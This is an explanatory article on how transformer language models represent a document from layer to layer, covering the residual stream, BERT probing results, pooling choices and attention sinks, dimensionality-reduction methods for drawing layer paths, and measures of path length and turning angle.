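# How large language models represent a document from layer to layer

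## How a document passes through a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It passes a text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. At every point in the stack, the text is represented by a set of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and every layer changes them. A researcher with access to a model's weights can save the vectors after each layer and study them as a path, looking at where it begins, how far it moves and where it bends. The researcher can also find the layer at which the grammar of a sentence or the subject of the document can first be read from the vectors.

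### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, so 1,000 tokens make a page or two of prose. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a text on rivers as in a text on loans, so any later difference between the two has to come from the layers.

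A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the other tokens' keys to get scores, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the other tokens' values into the token's vector. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, 32 in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The second part, the feed-forward block, treats each token separately. In the same model, it expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mainly routing and combining information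 across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a description that Barez and colleagues trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. With h(l) for the hidden states after layer l, and h(0) for the embeddings, the update is

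h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where f stands for everything the next layer's attention and feed-forward block add. Apply the rule repeatedly and the hidden state at any depth turns out to be the embedding plus the sum of all additions so far. This is why "path" is more than a figure of speech here: successive hidden states lie in the same d-dimensional space, and the step between two of them is exactly what one layer wrote.

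In the short formula, f changes from one layer to the next because every layer has its own weights. The formula also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most derivations treat as part of the neighbouring operations. And h has to mean the vectors of all tokens together, because attention makes a token's next hidden state depend on the hidden states of any other tokens in its context as well as on its own. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) also defines the state at a layer as the vectors of all tokens.

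A document of n tokens in a model with L layers yields n × (L+1) vectors of length d. The extra one per token is the embedding. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) describes each position in a 12-layer model as carrying one vector through thirteen states. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, a 1,000-token document of fewer than 4,000 characters yields 33,000 vectors, or about 135 million numbers. The largest Llama 3, with 126 layers and vectors of length 16,384, would produce about 2.1 billion numbers for the same document. Studies of whole documents therefore usually begin by reducing each layer to a single vector, either the average over all tokens or the hidden state of the last token.

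### Layer path and token path

In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is the verb. If each word is one token, a 32-layer model produces a 5 × 33 grid of 165 hidden states.

| Layer | The | old | man | the | boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (output) | | | L | | |
| 17 to 31 | | | L | | |
| 16 | T | T | L and T | T | T |
| 1 to 15 | | | L | | |
| 0 (embeddings) | | | L | | |

The cells marked L form the *layer path* of "man", its 33 hidden states from the embedding to the output. The cells marked T form the *token path* at layer 16, the five hidden states at that depth in word order. A whole document also has a layer path. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, build it by averaging each row of the grid, which gives L+1 points in order of depth for a model with L layers.

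Papers use "trajectory" for both the layer path, which follows one word's representation from layer to layer, and the token path, which runs from word to word within a layer. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the first "vertical" and the second "horizontal", but most readers will have to work out from the formulas which path a paper describes. The formulas look alike because King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measure the angle between two successive steps from word to word, while Pandey and colleagues measure the same angle from layer to layer. King and colleagues report that average curvature in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, is lowest around layer 23, which means that successive words lie closest to a straight line at that depth. This does not imply that the representation of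 any one word travels straight through those layers.

The token path and a word's own layer path can change together. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured both in Qwen3-4B on English stories and found that both became straighter at the last word of a sentence. Finding this required measuring the two paths separately, and the result comes from only one model.

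In a third usage, "trajectory" means how one token's representation changes as words are added to the sentence around it. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) tracks this in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, including in sentences that mislead the reader like "The old man the boats". All three models are encoders. In a decoder, words added to the right of the token would not change its representation.

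### Why encoders and decoders differ

In an encoder, such as Google's BERT, attention runs in both directions, so the vector for "man" can take in information from "the boats" as early as layer 1. In a decoder, such as a GPT or Llama model, a causal mask sets the attention weight to zero for every later token. All 33 hidden states of "man" are therefore the same whether the text continues with "the boats" or with "sat down". If "the boats" requires a new reading of the sentence, that reading can appear only in the vectors for "the", "boats" and later tokens.

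In a decoder, only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole text. In a 1,000-token document, the first token has access only to itself, the tenth to ten tokens, and the average token to about 500. This doesn't hinder text generation, since the model has to predict each token from the ones before it anyway, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a single vector for a document. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) notes that classifiers built on BERT usually work from the first token, normally a special marker in front of the text, while those built on GPT-2 work from the last. Many developers of document embeddings remove the mask from a decoder and train it further, but *Causal2Vec* (2025) argues that many models do not benefit from this change. Its own method keeps the mask, processes the text with a small encoder first, and gives the decoder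 the result as an extra token.

The difference between encoders and decoders also appears in the depth at which their representations change most sharply. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, ran 31 models on the inputs of 30 benchmark tasks and located the layer where the main directions of variation among the texts turned most sharply. On average, that layer was 56% of the way through embedding models built on encoders, 89% through embedding models built on decoders, and 78% through ordinary decoder language models. These groups differ in training as well as in attention, so the attention mask may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a finding about the middle layers of BERT, an encoder, may not hold for Llama, a decoder.

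### From probing BERT to following the path

The best-known early account of what a model works out at each depth came from probing BERT in 2019. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to test whether some property can be read from them.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT's weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. They measured which layers the probes relied on and how much the score improved with each additional layer. In the 24-layer version, parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntax seemed to become readable before meaning. This order was clearer than the exact layers involved. For many tasks the score improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the probes put most of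 their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this difference to easy examples that can be labelled from shallow cues. Some of the semantic information was spread almost evenly over the network.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran ten sentence-level tests on each layer of the 12-layer BERT and summed up the result as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle, semantics at the top. Their scores fit that summary only loosely:

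| Property | Their category | Best layer | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 |
| Swapped word order | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 12 | 65.2 |

One semantic property peaks at an earlier layer than two syntactic ones, though it is debatable whether the number of a subject is semantic at all. Tense hardly has a peak, since its score stays within half a point from layer 5 to layer 12.

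Other findings from the time were even less clear-cut. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, cites a third 2019 study, by Liu and colleagues, in which parts of speech were easiest to read from the middle layers rather than the early ones, and notes that all three studies used different tests. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the information was more spread out than the best layer for each task suggests. All this work concerns encoders and mostly single sentences, so it is weak evidence about how a decoder represents a document. Later work, such as *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), links the timing of grammatical information to which words attention makes available.

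A more basic objection is that a probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Pandey and colleagues study the path itself for this reason. Measuring a path's length and the sharpness of its turns requires no labels, so researchers can study how the representation moves without first choosing a property. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to treat the layers as stages of one movement rather than as separate snapshots. The residual update has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the standard way to approximate a continuous motion by short straight moves.

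Studies of these paths still tend to rely on labels, however. To interpret their curves, Pandey and colleagues sorted 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens into five categories, such as ambiguous words and multi-step reasoning, with a hypothesis for each. *Truth as a Trajectory* found that no fixed measure of motion worked across all its models and datasets, and then trained a classifier on the paths. A bend in a path shows that something changed at that depth, but identifying what changed still requires comparing texts that differ in a known way.

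### Three senses of "resolved"

When a paper reports that a model has "resolved" a text's grammar or topic by some layer, the claim can mean any of three things.

A property is **readable** at a layer if a probe can recover it from the hidden states there. The BERT results use this sense. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may pick up a correlated cue, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that low accuracy does not prove the property is absent. Some properties are readable even in an untrained network. At layer 12, the sentence-length score of Jawahar and colleagues was 69.5 for the trained BERT and 90.9 for an untrained copy. The label a probe recovers can also change between layers. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes of Tenney and colleagues first labelled Toronto a place and only at later layers an organisation, the sports team.

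A document's representation has settled when it stops changing from one layer to the next, whatever it contains. Jiang and colleagues measure this by taking each text's nearest neighbours at one layer and checking how many are still its neighbours at the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in decoder-based embedding models was 0.144 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, while in encoder-based ones it was only 0.015 higher. They also compare how each layer groups the texts with how the final layer groups them. Neither measure needs labels, but the choice of measure matters because texts can keep the same neighbours while all the vectors rotate together.

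A model **uses** information if its output depends on it. Only an intervention can test this, and the standard one is amnesic probing. The experimenter finds the direction along which a probe reads the property, subtracts the hidden state's component along that direction, and lets the model continue. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) states that if a model uses syntax to predict words, removing the syntax should harm its predictions more than removing an equal amount of random information, and restoring the syntax should make them recover. The original work, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), concluded that parts of speech and dependencies matter for word prediction, but also that high probe accuracy at a layer does not mean that later layers use the information. One possible reason is that the model has already used it in an earlier layer. A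 null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information in a direction the probe did not find.

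## Extracting and drawing the path of a document

To get a document's layer path, a researcher runs the text through the model once, saves the hidden states at every layer and reduces each layer's states to a single vector. The researcher then normalises the vectors, compares them and projects them into two dimensions for plotting. Each step can change the apparent shape of the path, yet papers tend to cover them in a few lines of their methods sections.

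### Saving the hidden states

Hugging Face's Transformers library, a standard tool for running open models, returns the hidden states of every layer if the user switches on one option. Pandey and colleagues store only the L+1 averages for each text. This saves a lot of disk space, but anyone who wants to try a different kind of pooling later must run the model again.

A layer can also yield more than one vector per token. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, save six. Two are the residual stream itself, after attention has added its output and again after the feed-forward block has. The other four are those two outputs before the addition and the rescaled inputs to each part. Their texts came from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64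 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B. (They name the large version of GPT-2, but they number its layers from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest one.)

GPT-2 and Llama models rescale the residual stream once more after the final layer, and the library's last saved state comes after this rescaling. Ning and colleagues found that the vectors grow sharply in the last layer and shrink again at the rescaling, so a path that ends on this state includes a move caused by the rescaling rather than by a layer.

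### Averaging, the last token and the sink

Pooling turns a layer's token vectors into a single vector. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) lists three common methods: averaging, taking the last token's vector, and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate. Suppose a layer's vectors for a three-token text are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 1). Averaging gives (2, 1), taking the last token's vector gives (4, 1), and max pooling gives (4, 2).

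The average weights all token vectors equally, although in a decoder the early ones are computed from almost none of the text. It can also stay the same while the token vectors change. If the next layer turned (2, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 2) into (2, 0), each vector would move about 2.8 units, but their average would remain (1, 1). The last token's vector is computed from the whole text, but the model also uses it to predict the next word, which may have little to do with the document's subject.

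A worse problem with averaging in practice is that the first token can dominate the result. In many models this token is an attention sink, which means it receives much of the attention but carries little content, and in the middle layers its vector is far longer than the others. If a sink at (300, 0) is added before the three tokens, the average becomes (306/4, 3/4), or (76.5, 0.75).

| Pooling method | Three tokens | With the sink in front |
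|---|---|---|
| Average | (2, 1) | (76.5, 0.75) |
| Last token | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Largest value per coordinate | (4, 2) | (300, 2) |
| Average of unit-length vectors | (0.66, 0.41) | (0.74, 0.31) |

A second text has tokens (0, 4), (1, 3) and (2, 5), whose average is (1, 4). The averages of the two texts point 49 degrees apart. Putting the same sink in front of both texts reduces the angle to 1.7 degrees. Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions) rises from 0.65 to 0.9996, so two quite different texts are almost the same by this measure.

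In a 1,000-token document whose other 999 tokens average (2, 1), the same sink shifts the average only to (2.30, 1.00). A sink therefore distorts the average of a short prompt much more than that of a long document, so a comparison between texts of different lengths partly measures the difference in length.

The length of the first token's vector also depends on the layer. Ning and colleagues fed GPT-2 and LLaMA every token in their vocabularies as the first and only token of a text. On average, the vectors were very long in the middle layers but not in the first few or the last few. The averaged path of a short text can therefore move far away after a few layers and return near the end, whatever the text is about.

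### Removing the distortion

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the average, as Ning and colleagues do for many of their pictures. Dropping the token's vector is safer than deleting the token from the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary trigger massive activations (a few enormous coordinates) when they stand first, so if the researcher deletes the start marker, the next token takes over its role. By contrast, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that without the start marker, massive activations disappear from Google's Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models, but only shrink in Gemma-3. All the Gemma models also predict text less well without the marker.

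Dropping one vector may not be enough for a long document, which contains many full stops and newlines. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also shows that these tokens can develop massive activations in much the same way as the first token.

Normalising each token's vector to length 1 before averaging handles these cases without a list of tokens to exclude. In the example above, it gives the sink a quarter of the total weight. The order matters because normalising after averaging turns (76.5, 0.75) into (0.9999, 0.0098), which still points almost exactly along the sink. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, pool first but then clip extreme coordinates at the 95th percentile before normalising, which limits the effect of a few enormous values.

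Normalising the vectors discards their lengths. Ning and colleagues found that ordinary tokens' vectors grow steadily with depth, so the long vectors of the late layers dominate a picture drawn without normalisation. Normalising prevents this, but it also hides the growth and anything the model encodes in it.

Centring means subtracting the average over all documents at a given layer. In the example, the two pooled vectors with the sink are (76.5, 0.75) and (75.75, 3), and their mean is (76.125, 1.875). Subtracting it leaves (0.375, −1.125) and its negative. Centring the averages without the sink gives (0.5, −1.5) and its negative, so centring recovers the direction of the difference between the documents, but at three quarters of its size. With only two texts the centred vectors are always opposite, so a real comparison needs many more. This works because the sink added the same amount to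 both averages. It would fail for texts of 4 and 400 tokens, since the sink makes up a quarter of one average and a 400th of the other. Centring each layer separately also removes any movement that all the documents share, so it suits comparisons within a layer better than drawings of the whole path.

Some studies also divide each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates because of its scale. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, do this to averaged vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before training probes to recognise genres.

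### A test on long documents

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) compared averaging the hidden states of all tokens with using only the last token's, on long, real documents. The main text was a 1,631-token "identity document" in Russian that describes an AI agent's priorities, memory and commands. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand and compared them with seven documents in the same format about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct processed each text once, and Vasilenko pooled the hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24. Vasilenko then tested whether the eight versions of the identity document were closer to each other than to the seven other documents, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

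With averaging, they did. At layer 8 the mean distance was 0.0106 among the versions of the document and 0.0260 between them and the other agents' documents. At layer 16 the figures were 0.0121 and 0.0329, and at layer 24 they were 0.0070 and 0.0221. At layers 8 and 24 the separation was complete, in that every pair of versions was closer together than any version was to another agent's document. Gemma 2 9B gave the same result. With the last token, the difference disappeared. Vasilenko also repeated the test on Llama with shortened documents, and these are the distances at layer 8:

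| Text used | Average: same agent | Average: different agents | Last token: same agent | Last token: different agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| First 512 tokens | 0.0141 | 0.0248 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| First 256 tokens | 0.0106 | 0.0153 | 0.760 | 0.772 |

For whole documents at layer 8, Vasilenko reports an effect size (Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by a standard deviation) of 1.91 for averaging and 0.05 for the last token. The 1.91 is oddly low, since the published means and standard deviations give about 4.4 by the usual formula, which divides by the spread within each group. Dividing by the spread of all 84 distances together gives 1.9, but with 28 distances in one group and 56 in the other, that method cannot give more than about 2.1. The effect sizes Vasilenko reports for averages over shorter excerpts, 3.09 for the first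 512 tokens and 2.37 for the first 256, must therefore come from a different formula. Vasilenko concludes that shortening the documents strengthens the effect, but the distances suggest the opposite. Different agents were 2.5 times as far apart as paraphrases in the full documents, 1.8 times at 512 tokens and 1.4 times at 256. The reported p-values, below 10^-27, are also too small, because the 84 distances come from only 15 documents and are not independent.

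Two structural controls test whether the averages reflect only the documents' format. In one, Vasilenko gave the other agents' documents the same command blocks as the original, which changed the mean distance on Llama by only 0.0009. The stricter control used three new documents about an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach, with the same eleven section headings, the same command vocabulary and nearly the same length as the original. Their distance from the original's versions was 0.0258 at layer 16 and 0.0182 at layer 24. Paraphrases were still much closer together, so content matters. But matching the structure closed about a third of the gap at layer 16 and a quarter at layer 24, more than the 15% that Vasilenko gives. On Gemma, the stricter control made no significant difference at those two layers.

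Average pooling clearly showed a document-level difference that raw last-token distances did not, though the evidence comes from one model and one original document. Vasilenko takes the last token to reflect mainly what is likely to come next. This fits the finding that when documents are cut at token 512, so that each ends on a different word, the last-token distances more than triple. The shortened documents are therefore a poor test of whether the last token can summarise a document that ends properly.

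Comparing texts of different lengths can also be misleading. In the study, thirty random 88-word excerpts from the original document were, on average, 0.583 from the centre of its versions at layer 8, more than twenty times as far as full documents about entirely different agents. One possible reason is that the start token makes up a larger share of the average in a short text. It can't be the only reason, because an 88-word summary was much closer, at 0.248.

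### When the last token does well

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Probes had to detect 17 properties, such as an academic tone or a hedged claim. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The mean score was 0.770 for averaging, 0.764 for the last token and 0.502 for the first token. On Llama, the last token scored slightly higher than averaging. Six properties were easy for nearly every method, and five were close to impossible for all of them.

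The last token does nearly as well here but fails completely in Vasilenko's test, probably because the test here uses a probe. A probe can learn which directions of the last token's vector carry the property and ignore the rest, while cosine distance counts every direction, including those that only concern the next word. Vasilenko's result is more relevant to drawing paths and measuring distances.

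Whether the last token or the average works better also depends on training. *M3DR* (2025) trained a Gemma model to embed document pages for search, and the version that used the last token scored 49.3 on a retrieval benchmark, compared with 35.9 for the version that used averaging. Such training rewards a model for gathering the whole document into its final position. Without it, that position can be a bottleneck. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) argues that averaging avoids this because every token contributes directly to the pooled vector.

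Whether to average over tokens or take a single one also depends on whether the model is reading or writing. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They then checked whether the model placed two captions close together when a vision model placed their images close together. Averaging over the 128 tokens that Qwen wrote gave a better match than any single one of them. Averaging over the prompt was no better than taking a good token near its end, and the match was much weaker than for the written tokens (0.184 against 0.410). *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compared averaging over a step with taking its last token to find the faulty step in an AI agent's log. Averaging did better in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth.

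When an ordinary decoder reads the document, the average without the sink is the better default. But a path that appears with only one kind of pooling could be a product of that pooling. To check this, a researcher who has kept all the hidden states can easily repeat the analysis with the last token.

### PCA, UMAP and PHATE

To draw the path, the researcher has to reduce thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The picture shows each point's position along the first two directions. Because PCA projects the points linearly onto perpendicular directions, a straight path stays straight and distances never grow. Two points far apart in the picture are therefore far apart in the original space, but two points that coincide in the picture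 may differ greatly in a direction it omits.

PCA can also produce shapes that look meaningful but aren't. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long random walk (a path in which every step is random) in very many dimensions, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The walk's position on component k follows a cosine wave, cos(πkt/n), where t is the current step and n is the number of steps. If θ = πt/n, the first coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

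So PCA turns a random walk, whose steps are pure noise, into a smooth U-shaped curve with three quarters of the variance in two components. A layer path resembles such a walk in that each layer adds a step to the previous layer's output. The comparison isn't exact, because the proof assumes many steps and a 32-layer model yields only 33 points. It also applies most directly when the researcher fits PCA to a single path. Still, a smooth arc alone is not evidence that a model processes a document in orderly stages.

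Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe a similar problem in neuroscience, where PCA finds oscillations in any data that change smoothly over time. They also show three datasets with the same principal components: an ordinary cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points on the page so that linked ones stay close. This is good for finding clusters, but the distances between clusters mean little, and a continuous path can break into separate pieces. UMAP also starts from random numbers, so each run differs. Ning and colleagues found their GPT-2 plots very stable, but a few outliers sometimes squeezed nearly all the LLaMA points into a small area. Many runs fitted on 100,000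 points had no outliers, but nearly every run fitted on 500,000 had some, and a full day of adjusting settings did not fix the problem.

Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) designed PHATE for data that form continuous paths. *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data* introduced it as a way to keep both local and global structure. PHATE too begins by linking similar points. It then calculates how likely a random walker is to get from any point to any other by hopping between neighbours, as explained in *Sustained IFN signaling is associated with delayed development of SARS-CoV-2-specific immunity*, a medical study that used the method. PHATE places points close together if they have similar chances of reaching the rest.

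*Uncovering Trajectory and Topological Signatures in Multimodal Pediatric Sleep Embeddings* (2026) applied PHATE and UMAP to the same night's recording of a sleeping child. PHATE drew a smooth path through time, while UMAP drew separate clusters. *Cell cycle controls long-range calcium signaling in the regenerating epidermis* also chose PHATE, because UMAP and the related method t-SNE tend to "shatter" paths. PHATE's picture of the sleep recording was presumably more accurate, because a night's sleep is continuous. But a network's layers are separate steps, and because PHATE favours smooth paths, it could make an abrupt change between two layers look gradual.

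A PHATE picture can also hide real differences. When Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues drew eight kinds of web text, such as news reports and personal blogs, the groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Probes could still partly separate them, with a score of up to 0.71 out of 1. The comparison is loose because the picture used vectors from a separate embedding model, while the probes used Mistral's hidden states.

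### One map for all layers

A document's path needs the same axes at every layer. Suppose a document sits at (3, 1) at both layer 10 and layer 11, and the documents as a group are centred on (0, 0) at both. At layer 10 the documents spread most along the first coordinate, so PCA makes it the horizontal axis and draws the document at (3, 1). At layer 11 they spread most along the second coordinate, so a new PCA fitted to that layer swaps the axes and draws the document at (1, 3). The picture shows a move of 2.8 units, although the document's position in the model has not changed. Even if the spread stays the same, the sign of each PCA axis is arbitrary, so the picture can flip from one layer to the next. UMAP and PHATE fitted layer by layer have the same problem, and their pictures are even less comparable between layers.

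Pandey and colleagues avoid this by fitting a 50-component PCA on layer 0 and applying it unchanged to all later layers, followed by a UMAP also fitted on layer 0. The axes stay fixed, but they come from the embeddings, before the model has processed any context. An averaged text at layer 0 is little more than a bag of words. If later layers encode the document's subject in a direction in which the embeddings barely vary, the map leaves it out. For example, if all the variation at layer 0 lay in the first two of three coordinates, a map might keep only those two. Two documents at (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) at layer 20 would then both appear at (1, 0), although they are 10 units apart.

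Pandey and colleagues write that their fixed coordinates make the drawn paths reflect actual distances, but the paths leave out any movement outside the 50 components, and the UMAP step distorts distances within them. This doesn't affect their measurements, which they calculate in the full space.

The better solution is to fit one map on all layers together. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) draws the successive internal states of models that reason without writing words. It puts the states from every text and every step into one table, reduces the table's dimensions once, and then restores the order of the states. Ning and colleagues do the same with the layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. However, if the layers differ from each other more than the documents do, the first two components will mostly show depth, and the differences between documents may only appear in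 later components.

### What GPT-2 and LLaMA look like

To plot the layers, Ning and colleagues left out the first token, scaled all vectors to unit length and fitted a single PCA to all of them. They plotted only averages, either over passages or over positions in the text, because millions of separate points would be unreadable. GPT-2 and LLaMA both show a clear progression from layer to layer. In the averages over passages, GPT-2's layers also have a wavy outline, which comes from the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its embeddings. These vectors form a kind of high-dimensional helix. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention heads and has no such waves. Its early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones.

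They present as new the finding that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupy distinct regions of the plot across many layers. They took these outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream, in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and 6 to 27 of LLaMA. The separation appears with PCA, remains after scaling all the vectors to unit length, and appears again with UMAP, which they ran on individual vectors instead of averages. If the separation is real, each step of a layer path is the sum of two moves that tend to go in different directions, and a single arrow from one layer to the next doesn't show them separately.

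The evidence for this separation is visual, and all the texts were old books. Running the same passages through an untrained model would show whether the models learned the separation or whether it is a by-product of how the two parts are built. The separation also reveals nothing about individual documents, because averaging over passages removes the differences between them.

### Checks for a picture

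An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, is the most useful comparison. It shows how much of the shape comes from the architecture and the vocabulary. Two documents with different words have different averages even when the embeddings are random, so some separation by topic can appear without any training. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues included this control for their probes, and Pandey and colleagues for their measurements. (A figure caption in the latter paper mentions "mock data", so its design is a safer guide than its numbers.)

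Shuffling the text tests whether the path depends on more than the choice of words. Putting the tokens in random order leaves the average at layer 0 exactly the same, even in GPT-2, because the sum still contains the same embeddings and position vectors. Any difference between the two paths at later layers must therefore come from how the model processes word order. Pandey and colleagues shuffled the layers instead, which is a much weaker test because a random walk would also lose its smooth shape if its points were shuffled.

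Drawing the path with a second method helps show which features come from the first method's distortions. PCA and UMAP are a good pair because they distort in different ways. But the two plots can agree even when the vectors are faulty. For example, a sink token that dominates the averages will dominate both plots.

The last check is to calculate the distances in the full space. Ning and colleagues did this for the outliers in one of their UMAP pictures. One outlier came from a full stop in a passage of recipes, and many others came from vertical bars in a different passage. UMAP placed them at almost the same point, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was about 0.08, so their vectors were nearly at right angles.

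## Measuring how far a representation moves and how sharply it turns

A few numbers calculated in the full space can describe a path without the distortions of a two-dimensional drawing. They can still be misleading, because some depend on how many layers a model has or how long its vectors grow, and two similar-sounding measures can give different results for the same path.

### Length, chord and turning angle

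A path with the four states (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8) has steps (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), whose lengths are 3, 4 and 5. The path length is their sum, 12. The chord is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, √(6² + 8²) = 10. The length-to-chord ratio is therefore 12/10 = 1.2. A straight path has a ratio of 1, and a path that ends close to where it began has a very large ratio.

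The turning angle compares the directions of two successive steps. If v(l) is the step into layer l and v(l+1) is the step out of it, then

turning angle = arccos( v(l) · v(l+1) / (|v(l)| × |v(l+1)|) )

The steps that meet at (3, 0) have a dot product of 0, so the path turns by 90° there. At (3, 4) the dot product is 16, and dividing it by 4 × 5 gives a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of about 37°. An angle of 0° means the path goes straight on, and 180° means it reverses. Some papers report 1 minus the cosine instead of the angle, which is 1 for the first turn and 0.2 for the second.

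Adjacent-layer cosine compares two successive states instead of two successive steps. Between (3, 0) and (3, 4) it is 0.6. Between (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the second vector is simply twice the first, although this is the longest step of the path. (At (0, 0) the vector has no direction, so the first step has no cosine.)

These numbers should be compared with a baseline, the angle between two random directions. In thousands of dimensions, that angle is almost always close to 90°. Its cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so the angle is usually within about two degrees of 90°. Unrelated steps are therefore nearly perpendicular, and even an 80° angle is a sign that two steps partly share a direction.

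The ratio of path length to chord also has a baseline, which is √n for n perpendicular steps of equal length, because the chord is √n times one step. That is 3.5 for 12 layers and 5.7 for 32, so a deeper model gets a higher ratio even if its layers behave no differently. One long step lowers the ratio. With 31 perpendicular steps of length 1 and one of length 20, it is only 2.5.

### When the vectors grow

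Suppose a layer adds a step of length 5 at right angles to the current state. If the state has length 5, the cosine between the old and new states is 5/√50 = 0.71, a rotation of 45°. If the state has length 50, the same step gives a cosine of 50/√2525 = 0.995, a rotation of less than 6°.

This matters because hidden states grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in the small GPT-2, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found rapid growth in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some growth follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that the sum of L independent random vectors of length 1 has a length of about √L.

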